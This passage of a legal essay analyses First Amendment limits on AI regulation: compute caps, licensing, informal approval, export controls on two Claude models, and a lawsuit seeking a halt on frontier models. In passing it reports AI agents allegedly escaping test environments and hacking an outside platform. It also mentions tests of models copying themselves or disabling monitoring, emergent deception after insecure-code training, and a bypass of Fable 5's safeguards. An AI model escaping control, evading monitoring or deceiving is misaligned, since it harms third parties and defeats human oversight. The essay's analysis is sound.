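Under *Turner* and *TikTok*, the government could act before a catastrophe, but it would need evidence that large models can cause one and some reason to think they might. Testers can directly measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. For loss of control, the government would have to argue that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in the world, and a developer's expert would say that the testers had set up the situation to provoke that behaviour. In *TikTok*, the government also relied on a prediction about what China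 might do, but China had a long record of similar acts.

Congress could expect more deference than a state, since judges defer to the national government on security, as they did in *Holder*. But Congress should not rely on secret test results. In *TikTok*, the Court did not consider the classified evidence, and Gorsuch wrote that using evidence one side cannot see raises obvious constitutional concerns.

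The government's hardest task is to justify the threshold of 10^26 operations as smaller models improve. Suppose the best models trained below the threshold break into 20% of test networks and those trained above it break into 60%. The cap then prevents a large part of the danger. If the smaller models reach 55% within two years, the cap prevents very little. The developer could argue that most of the burden no longer advances the government's aim, and a cap can fail under *Ward* for that reason.

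Courts notice when technical facts are out of date. In 2004, the Supreme Court reviewed an order blocking a law on internet pornography and remarked that the facts in the record were more than five years old and no longer reflected the technology. Five years is a very long time in AI, so regular review of the threshold would help most if the statute required new test results every year and ended the cap when the results no longer supported it.

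### How much speech a cap would cost

Rule A leaves existing models in use and allows new ones up to the limit, so no subject or opinion would become unavailable. The Court upheld the law in *TikTok* even though that law threatened to close an entire platform.

A challenger would reply that quality matters, because a larger model might find a flaw in an argument that a smaller one misses, or give a patient an accurate answer where the smaller one gives a wrong one. This is a real loss, especially to readers. But the city's rule in *Ward* also affected the quality of expression, and the Court did not treat that as decisive.

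To justify the cap, the government has to show that models above the threshold are much more capable, while also arguing that models below it are good enough that the cap restricts little speech. A developer's lawyer would use each claim to challenge the other.

To show that a compute cap would reduce danger with little loss of speech, the government needs tests showing that extra compute improves a model's dangerous abilities much more than its ability to produce speech. Breaking into a network, for example, may require a model to plan and carry out a hundred steps without help, while a model that can manage only a few steps may write an excellent essay. If the two abilities improve together, the government would have to concede a larger loss of speech and argue that preventing the danger justifies it.

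### Security rules, testing and liability

A challenger would then propose other ways to reduce the danger.

Security rules would require developers to protect model weights from theft. They would help against criminals and foreign spies, but not against a paying customer who misuses the model or a model that acts on its own inside the company.

**Testing before release** would catch some dangerous models before the public could use them, but it would be too late to prevent harm during training or the developer's internal use. It may also burden speech at least as much as a cap, because officials might have to judge a model's answers and could refuse permission to release it. Gorsuch raised a similar problem in *TikTok*, noting that a ban on sending data abroad might require the government to monitor Americans' data.

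Liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to be careful without forbidding anything. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and liability for a model's outputs could make developers avoid whole subjects.

The challenger's strongest approach is to propose all three alternatives together, since each covers some of the others' gaps. The government would then have to identify the danger that remains, which is probably a model that its developer cannot control. The government would not lose under *Ward* and *Free Speech Coalition* just because a judge thought the alternatives would work well enough together, but it could lose under *McCullen* if the legislature had never seriously considered combining them.

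The Court's reference in *TikTok* to methods "already proven effective" favours the government here, because it is hard to prove that security rules or liability would prevent a kind of disaster that has not happened. The legislature would be best placed to defend a cap if it had tried gentler rules first and recorded where they failed, much as officials negotiated with TikTok for years. If it went straight to a cap because it feared there was no time to try those rules, it would need to explain the urgency.

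### The two sides at their best

A developer challenging Rule A would do best to rely on *McCullen*, where Massachusetts restricted speech at every clinic because of a problem at one. Rule A would similarly stop every large training run because some might be dangerous. A developer that guards its weights, removes hazardous material from its training data and monitors its model would face the same limit as a careless one. Restricting the careful developer's model would reduce speech without improving safety, and the legislature could have regulated the carelessness instead.

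The developer's argument is weak because it assumes that someone can identify the safe runs in advance. If neither the developer nor the government can tell before training what a model will be able to do, limiting careful developers does reduce the danger. *Ward* also helps the government, because the Court judged the city's rule by its relation to the overall problem rather than by whether it was needed in each case. The developer's argument becomes much stronger if testers learn to predict dangerous abilities from small trial runs.

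The developer could also argue that the cap ignores dangerous smaller models. That argument is unlikely to succeed on its own, because the Court repeated in *TikTok* that the government need not address every part of a problem at once.

The government would combine *O'Brien* with *TikTok* to argue that the cap limits a physical quantity for reasons that would apply even if the model wrote nothing. It would argue that Congress has relied on public evidence to predict a grave and perhaps irreversible harm, and that courts should respect that prediction. It would add that everyone can still speak through existing models and new ones below the limit.

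This argument has two weak points. One is the evidence linking the danger to 10^26 operations. The other is the comparison with the TikTok law, which the Supreme Court described as a "conditional ban" that the company could end by selling. Rule A gives developers no similar way to lift the cap, but it could offer a waiver to every developer that meets measurable conditions. A waiver would bring the law closer to *TikTok* and answer the complaint about careful developers, though the cap would then work partly as a permit system and would need fair procedures.

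A federal cap with an exit of this kind, recent test results and regular review would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. A flat federal cap with the same evidence would have a reasonable chance. A state that copied the numerical limit into a statute without making findings would probably lose if the court applied *McCullen* rigorously.

### A total ban on training

If Congress instead banned training any machine-learning model, the same test would apply because the ban would still be content-neutral, but the government would lose its best arguments under the fourth condition.

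Without a compute threshold, the government could no longer say that developers may express themselves through a smaller model. It would also restrict a great deal of harmless activity. A student who trains a small model on a laptop for a day uses roughly 10^17 operations, about a billionth of Rule A's limit. The evidence about cyberattacks and loss of control would not justify stopping her. Large runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can tell them apart from training on a laptop, which undercuts an argument the government might make that it cannot police a threshold.

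People could keep using existing models, which would soften the effect at first. But those models would gradually become outdated, and nobody could build a new one for a neglected language or an unpopular purpose. A six-month pause would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent ban, particularly if Congress used the time to gather evidence for a threshold.

If the ban also covered the use of existing models, it would shut off a whole medium of speech. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a suburb of St. Louis had banned nearly all signs at private homes to reduce clutter, and a resident wanted to put a small sign against the Gulf War in her window. The Supreme Court assumed that the sign ban was content-neutral but still ruled unanimously for her, because the town had almost completely shut off a distinctive and important way of speaking.

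## Licences and approved-model lists as prior restraints

A developer can work out for itself whether a planned training run is lawful under Rule A, the compute cap, but under Rule B, the approved-model list, it has to apply to an agency and wait for an answer. If the First Amendment covers the release of a model, that wait is a prior restraint. The government then needs both a good reason for keeping dangerous models off the list and a fair procedure for deciding which models are dangerous.

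### Why courts distrust permission

England required printers to have a licence until 1695, and Americans knew that history when they adopted the First Amendment. The modern cases began with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which concerned a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's weekly had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, often in antisemitic terms, and a judge ordered him to stop publishing. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four, reasoning that people libelled by a newspaper can sue it afterwards. It said the government could still block a few kinds of publication in advance, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

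*Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938) concerned a licence instead of a judge's order. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious tracts in a Georgia city that banned distributing literature of any kind without the city manager's written permission. The Court threw out her conviction even though she had never applied for permission, because it held the ordinance void on its face.

The objection to licensing is largely practical. A prosecutor has to prove a case in court to punish a publisher, but a licensing official can silence one simply by not acting on an application. The public never sees the speech that was blocked. Officials also face pressure to refuse, because they are blamed for harmful things they approve and seldom for useful things they stop. Staff at an AI agency would feel that pressure more than most.

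### Orders against a particular publication

Courts are most hostile to an order that forbids one identified publication. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began printing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop it. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In its unsigned opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden. The test lawyers usually quote, that a court may block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which one other justice joined. Mark and Scher attribute it to the Court as a whole, which makes the standard look more settled than it is.

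The government did win such an order in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, based on public sources and interviews, on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The trial judge in Wisconsin doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, and because Congress had passed a statute authorising an order in this case.

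The order lasted about six months. Before the appeals court could rule, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran its article. No higher court reviewed the order, so *Progressive* shows only that one judge was willing to stop a technical publication. As the letter showed, such an order becomes useless once somebody else has the information, and model weights are very easy to copy.

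Mark and Scher use these two cases to assess a law that would classify AI research in the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. Their argument has four steps:

1. Academic research is protected speech, and commercial research probably is too, perhaps with less protection.
2. A secrecy stamp does not stop anyone by itself. The Vietnam papers were already classified when the *Times* printed them.
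3. To enforce the stamp, the government has to obtain an order against publication, which is a classic prior restraint.
4. It must then show direct, immediate and irreparable damage, using hard evidence.

The third step leaves out some options. The government can prosecute after publication, although, as they note, it often avoids this because a trial may reveal more secrets. It can also make secrecy a condition of a job or clearance. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's review. Classification is therefore much more workable for research inside government programmes than for a paper by a university group that has signed no such agreement.

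On the fourth step, they wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government would have stronger evidence now, because AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. But those incidents show what particular models did. To stop a paper, the government would have to prove that publishing it would cause comparable harm, and publishing a method for training models 10% more cheaply is much less directly dangerous than publishing the sailing date of a troopship.

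### Licences that depend on content

A licensing scheme covers many speakers and does not forbid any particular work in advance. Courts sometimes accept one even when the licensor examines content, but they insist on procedure. In 1962 Maryland still required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, a film the censors would have had no reason to reject, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. The state convicted him. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed and set out three safeguards:

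1. The censor has the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.
2. Before a court has ruled, the censor may hold up the film only for the shortest practicable time.
3. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Maryland's film-licensing scheme had none of these safeguards. An exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court himself, and he could not show the film until the case ended, however long it took. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the state could have convicted him for showing it even though no judge had found it obscene.

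The time limits are strict. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days to pass before the city had to go to court. Testing a model takes far longer than watching a film, so a court might allow an AI agency more time. But an agency that took four months to review each model, with no duty to justify the delay to a judge, would be at serious legal risk if its grounds for refusal concerned content.

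### Neutral permits and official discretion

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) is much more helpful to a government that wants a licensing scheme. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. The Free Speech Center explains that officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse only on 13 listed grounds. Campaigners for legal marijuana who had been refused a rally permit argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the rule applied to picnics and football games as well as rallies and was meant to share out limited space and protect the parks.

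A neutral permit scheme must still contain adequate standards for the official's decision and allow effective court review. Campaigners objected that one ordinance said officials "may" refuse a permit, which seemed to let officials waive the rules for groups they liked. The U.S. Supreme Court did not read the word that way, so it upheld the ordinance.

The ordinance in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) lacked such standards. It required an annual permit for newspaper boxes on public property and let the mayor refuse one for any reason he chose to state. The Supreme Court struck down the mayor's power by four votes to three, although nobody had shown that he had abused it. An editor who needs the mayor's approval every year may soften an article about him, and no court could detect that. The Court therefore allowed the newspaper to challenge the ordinance on its face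 without first applying for a permit.

That privilege is limited to laws with a close enough connection, or "nexus", to expression or to conduct commonly associated with it. The Court gave building permits as an example of a law that lacks this connection, because they are rarely an effective way to censor. A developer would have a good argument that releasing a language model is more like placing a newspaper box than constructing a building, particularly because a developer that releases several models a year would have to return to the same officials each time.

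*FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990) falls between the film-board and park cases. Dallas licensed sexually oriented businesses, including bookshops and cinemas, and required health, fire and building inspectors to approve the premises first, but set the inspectors no deadline. The grounds for refusal did not concern any particular book or film, but the businesses sold expression and could be left waiting indefinitely for a licence. The Supreme Court held the scheme invalid for them. Three justices in the majority would have required a deadline and prompt access to a court but would not have made the city bear the burden of proof. Three others wanted all the *Freedman* safeguards.

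The Dallas case may be a closer comparison for Rule B than the Chicago case. The Chicago park rule covered every large gathering, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations mostly covers companies whose models write text. Models also do not compete for space as two rallies in the same park do. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's permit requirement for door-to-door canvassing, even though the village gave a free permit to anyone who filled in a form. The neutral procedure was not enough because the village had no adequate reason to require a permit. The government would therefore have to justify requiring AI developers to get permission at all, by identifying a danger that later punishment cannot undo.

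### Mark and Scher's case for licensing

Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably accept a licence for releasing models. They reason as follows:

1. Legislators should assume, to be safe, that the First Amendment covers model development or outputs.
2. A licence is an administrative prior restraint, not a classic one, because a developer can obtain approval by meeting known standards.
3. Courts accept such restraints if they have clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. A content-neutral scheme does not need these safeguards.
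4. Safety tests aim at conduct, such as seeking power or scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They can therefore be content-neutral and face only intermediate scrutiny.
5. If a court disagrees and applies strict scrutiny, the government can rely on *Holder* and model its tests on the risk policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

The second half of the third step goes too far. Under *Thomas*, Chicago did not have to follow the *Freedman* procedure, but it still needed standards and court review, and an agency without them would probably lose a legal challenge. The fifth step is also weak. A company's own policy may show that a test is feasible, but a challenger could cite the same policy to argue that voluntary measures make the licence unnecessary.

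Their view that weights are not speech affects only part of this argument. If they are right, a permit requirement for publishing weights would escape most First Amendment review, apart from claims by users and researchers. The view would not protect a permit requirement for offering a model through an API, because the weights never leave the company and the public receives only outputs, which they expect courts to protect as the user's speech. It is also irrelevant to research classification, since a paper is speech whether or not weights are. The five steps assume that the First Amendment applies, so they could survive a ruling that weights are speech, but the government would then depend heavily on the claim about conduct.

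That claim is sound for some tests. If testers give a model a chance to copy itself to another computer, or to switch off its monitoring software, they are measuring what it does. They may read the model's written reasoning, but only as evidence of why it acted.

The claim fails for weapon instructions. Mark and Scher write that stopping a model from producing them is more like banning conduct than banning speech, because the purpose is to prevent misuse by the person who reads them. Yet they later accept that such instructions would still be speech. Six months after they wrote, the Supreme Court held in *Chiles* that a state cannot turn talk into conduct by calling it conduct. Mark and Scher also contrast safety tests with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The contrast shows that a weapons test need not be political censorship, but such a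 test could still be content-based, like Rule C.

They raise a subtler objection themselves. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. If training has such wide side effects, retraining a model to pass a safety test may also change how it talks about politics or religion. They hope that better understanding of models will reduce the problem. A government lawyer could add that an unintended side effect is at most an incidental burden on speech. That argument would be weaker if developers could pass the test only by making their models refuse to discuss large areas of ordinary science.

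### Three drafts of Rule B

The outcome depends mostly on what the agency may consider when it decides whether to list a model.

| Draft | What the agency considers | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Training compute, and protection of the weights against theft | *Thomas*, or *FW/PBS* if the rule mainly reaches companies that sell expression |
| Tested | Results on tests for dangerous capabilities | *Thomas* or *Freedman*, depending on the test |
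| Discretionary | Whether release is in the public interest | *Lakewood* |

Suppose the measured draft gives the agency 30 days to check the developer's compute records against a published security standard. If the agency finds no specific failure by then, the model goes on the list automatically. A developer can appeal any refusal to a court. A judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold this version if the government could show that stolen models are a real danger.

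The security standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, so it would serve no purpose for a developer that wants to publish them. If the agency refused every such developer for failing to keep its weights secret, the measured draft would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold. A court would then want evidence that open release is itself dangerous, which is a different and harder case to make.

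The measured draft's procedure should be enough for the tested draft's content-neutral tests, such as the one on breaking into a copied network. The pathogen test is probably content-based, so a court would apply strict scrutiny and also require the *Freedman* safeguards.

*Freedman* is awkward to apply to AI. A judge reviewing a film censor's decision had to decide whether the film was obscene and therefore unprotected. There is no equivalent category of unprotected models, and a model that fails the pathogen test may produce millions of lawful answers for every dangerous one. Keeping the model off the list would suppress the lawful answers too. The government could reply that the developer may retrain the model to withhold the dangerous answers and apply again. Even so, this version is weaker than a narrow form of Rule C, which penalises only the dangerous instructions.

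The discretionary draft would almost certainly fail if a court found the nexus to expression that *Lakewood* requires. It has the same flaw as an open-ended waiver from Rule A. A developer could sue without applying, as Lovell did not need to apply, and without proving that any official had acted badly.

A legislature may still want to give officials discretion because fixed tests go out of date. Under the ordinary federal procedure that Mark and Scher describe, a significant rule can go through 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and a second 90-day review, which add up to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Congress could shorten the process by statute, which would be much safer than letting officials decide each application without a written test.

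### Permitted models and forbidden models

A legislature could reverse Rule B's presumption and let developers release any model except those that the agency names on a forbidden list. Both rules might end up allowing the same models, but the agency's delay would block a release only under a list of permitted models, whether the agency was slow, short of staff or afraid of blame. To block a release with a forbidden list, the agency has to act, and it can be made to give reasons each time.

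A list of forbidden models is therefore easier to defend as a whole, but each entry is legally riskier because an order that names one model looks more like the order against *The Progressive* than like a park permit. The agency would need strong evidence about that model and should have to present it to a judge quickly.

The forbidden list also protects the public less than an approved-model list would. A company that offers a model only through an API can switch it off on the day the agency lists it, but once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. The government could therefore reasonably argue for requiring permission before open release and relying on a forbidden list for everything else, though a challenger would then say that the law disfavours the developers who share most.

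### Permission to train and permission to publish

Regulators could also require a permit earlier, before training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the examples Mark and Scher suggest following for AI, separates permission to build a reactor from permission to operate it. They discuss permits for training, weights and API access largely together, but each carries different constitutional risks.

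A permit to train resembles a building permit. There is no output yet for an official to dislike, and *Corley* does not protect running a training program, because that is a command to a machine, so the nexus to expression is weaker. But the government also has less evidence at this stage. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the government would have to rely on size, security and experience with earlier models. The permit would become much more suspect if applicants had to disclose which books and newspapers they planned to train on.

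A permit to publish weights applies closer to the point where the public receives something. It may be the easiest permit to defend if courts decide that weights are not speech, because it still lets people use the model through an API. If courts decide that weights are speech, at least when researchers share them to communicate a finding, it becomes the hardest to defend, because it restricts publishing itself. A legislature that does not want to depend on how courts rule could exempt small exchanges between researchers under secure conditions, or require a permit to train instead.

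### Approval without a statute

Congress has not enacted anything like Rule B, but federal officials have begun to approve releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, traces how this happened in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026). An executive order of June 2 stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials which partners were taking part. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models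 and did not publish it.

The First Amendment does not apply when a developer freely agrees to wait, but officials who threaten a developer cannot defend themselves by saying they issued no formal rule. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about them. Although the commission had no power to punish anyone, the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

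The Center for American Progress infers a threat from the timing, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible but would be hard to prove in court, particularly while OpenAI describes its conduct as cooperation. If a court did find coercion, the system would have most of the faults of the discretionary draft. Twelve days is not a long delay, but no public document states what standard a model has to meet, how long officials may take, or how a developer can appeal.

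Secrecy also makes it difficult to tell a security review from a review of opinions. The think tank imagines officials demanding changes to a model's content, or giving one political party early access before an election. It does not report that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes a statute that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Disclosure and court review would remove much of the constitutional problem if the statute also set a standard.

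### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the administration considered restricting open-weight models, many of the best of which come from Chinese companies. Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it appeared (Techdirt, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good (ChinaTechNews.com, *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*, 2026). He did want export controls on chips, mandatory safety testing, and action against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight models*, 2026). Techdirt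 dismisses these proposals as a ban on everything that makes the models good.

The three positions carry different legal risks. Mandatory testing matches the draft of Rule B that requires testing, and whether a court upheld it would depend on the tests. Penalties for copying a competitor's model would punish the copying, regardless of what the resulting model writes. A flat ban on Chinese open-weight models would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The Chinese developers probably could not invoke the First Amendment from abroad, but American users could rely on *Lamont*, the case about foreign propaganda sent by mail.

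The government would cite *TikTok*, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. A model that runs on a user's own computer need not send anything to its maker, so the concern about data collection largely disappears. If officials had evidence that the models plant hidden flaws in code they write for American companies, that would be a good alternative justification. Fear that the models repeat the Chinese government's views would not work as a justification, because it is an objection to content.

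### The suit for a court-ordered halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. No legislature has done this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, opens by alleging that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform.

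The plaintiffs are private groups, but a judge's order is an act of government. In 1971 the Supreme Court threw out an Illinois order that a property broker had won against a neighbourhood group that was handing out leaflets about his sales methods. The Court treated the order as a prior restraint even though a private citizen had asked for it.

The complaint also argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Minnesota said the same of Near's newspaper, a comparison that would help the defendants. The plaintiffs have a better comparison in *Arcara*, where a general nuisance law closed a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. California's unfair competition law is also general, and the plaintiffs object to hacking and loss of control rather than to anything a chatbot has said about politics. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier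 AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers is clearly conduct. Developing "artificial general intelligence" is much vaguer, and a company could not easily tell whether it had violated an order against it.

A halt ordered by a judge would be harder to defend than the same halt in a statute. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a content-neutral injunction must burden no more speech than necessary, which is a stricter test than the usual one for content-neutral laws. The judge would also have no legislative findings to defer to. An order against a specific practice, such as running AI agents on the internet without monitoring, would be much easier to defend than an order against all new models.

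Some states have asked for conditions instead of a complete halt. Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. That would create a permit system by court order, and the judge would have to say what standards the outside overseers must apply. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As a standard, "human values" is close to "the public interest" and is open to the same objection. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but a voluntary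 pause raises no First Amendment question.

If a judge does order a halt, the companies will have to obey the order while they appeal, even if it is later found unconstitutional. Lovell could ignore an invalid ordinance and win, but the rule for court orders is stricter. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil-rights leaders who had ignored an Alabama judge's order against marching, because they had not first asked a court to lift it.

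## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two Claude models

An export licence is also a form of permission, and the executive branch can require one without a new statute or a court order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get one, and most users lost access to two of the company's models for more than two weeks.

### How export controls treat chips, weights and answers

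The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the item, its destination and how the recipient will use it. Most of the rules are public, but BIS can also confidentially notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence.

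Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled source code to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export.

These rules fit some parts of an AI system much better than others:

| What the foreign recipient gets | Treatment under export rules | Free-speech risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Controlled goods that need a licence for China and some other countries | Low |
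| Model weights | A file that BIS can control much like other technology | Depends on whether sharing weights is speech |
| Remote access to a model | Traditionally a service outside the rules | Higher, because users lose the model's outputs |
| Particular answers | Controlled if they contain listed technical information | High, because the control depends on subject |

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and it capped chip exports to many countries. The rule exempted published weights, so unlike the old encryption rules, which had stopped Bernstein and Junger from posting code, it would not have stopped a researcher from posting a model online. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

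A model's answers are harder to control. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing export rules cover answers containing controlled information, such as a design for missile guidance. The Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four American developers, and every model produced information that the rules would probably cover. On this view, the company running the model is the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering. The exclusion for published information would not always apply, because an answer written for one user has not been published.

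Like Rule C, a control on answers about missile guidance applies because of the answers' subject. But in 2012 the Ninth Circuit called the controls on military technical data content-neutral when it upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, an engineer who had tried to send naval technology to China. The court relied on the government's purpose. Three years later, in *Reed*, the Supreme Court rejected that approach for laws whose text singles out a subject, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning is now doubtful. A narrow control on weapon designs might still pass strict scrutiny.

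### The order of June 12

On June 12, BIS sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Claude Fable 5, its new public model, and Claude Mythos 5, a more capable related model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter required a licence to send either model abroad or to release it to a foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut off all users. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

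Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that foreign users could exploit the weakness to attack computer systems. If they were right, the government needed to act quickly, and publishing the details would have taught others the method. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already public, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

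Access returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The department dropped the requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The technology site Noqta reports that Lutnick also warned in his letter that controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

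### Whether Commerce had the power

The statutory objections are substantial, and a court would probably consider them before any constitutional one. The letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a listed group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

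The essay's main objection is that using a model over the internet does not "release" it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained about this. The essay answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, work backwards from it to source code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of questions. A rule against bulk querying would deal with that laboratory without cutting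 off everyone else.

Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The statute helps explain why Commerce could act before writing a general rule, but not why answering a prompt is an export. If the administration had kept the Diffusion Rule, Commerce would have had an existing category for model weights, but the rule would not have settled the question of remote access.

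Rozenshtein, who argues that weights are not speech, has suggested another theory, under which individual answers would count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled items. This would solve the problem of release, because users do receive the answers. But the order named the models, not any kind of answer, and the theory would bring back the free-speech problem of regulating by subject.

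### Legion's lawsuit and the Berman Amendment

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction.

Legion claims that the order exceeds the government's powers under the export-control statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and violates the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials". The phrase comes from the Berman Amendment, a limit Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. It stops the president from using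 emergency economic powers to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of materials such as books, films and news feeds. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok.

The argument has some force because a chatbot's written answer looks more like a news feed than a machine part. The June letter's reliance on the export-control statute instead of IEEPA does not defeat the argument. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack, but the statute behind those regulations adopts it by barring the government from restricting exports that IEEPA's exemptions protect.

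The government has two better arguments. The amendment does not protect exports controlled on national-security grounds under an older export statute, and the government could argue that this exception carries over to that statute's replacement. Treasury also interprets the amendment in its regulations as covering only material that already exists, and a model's output does not exist until the user asks for it. Legion could reply that the model itself was already finished, though a file of weights resembles a book much less than the model's output does.

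Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act has a separate problem, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from review under that act. Legion would probably have to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The government could ask the judge to dismiss the suit as moot. Legion could respond that the case is not moot because the government remains free to issue a similar order, and Lutnick's reported warning would support that argument.

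### Which free-speech test would apply

The order named two models and a class of recipients, but no subject or opinion. A court would therefore probably start with intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did for the law that named TikTok. The special characteristic that justified singling out Fable 5 would be its ability to find software flaws, combined with safeguards that people could bypass.

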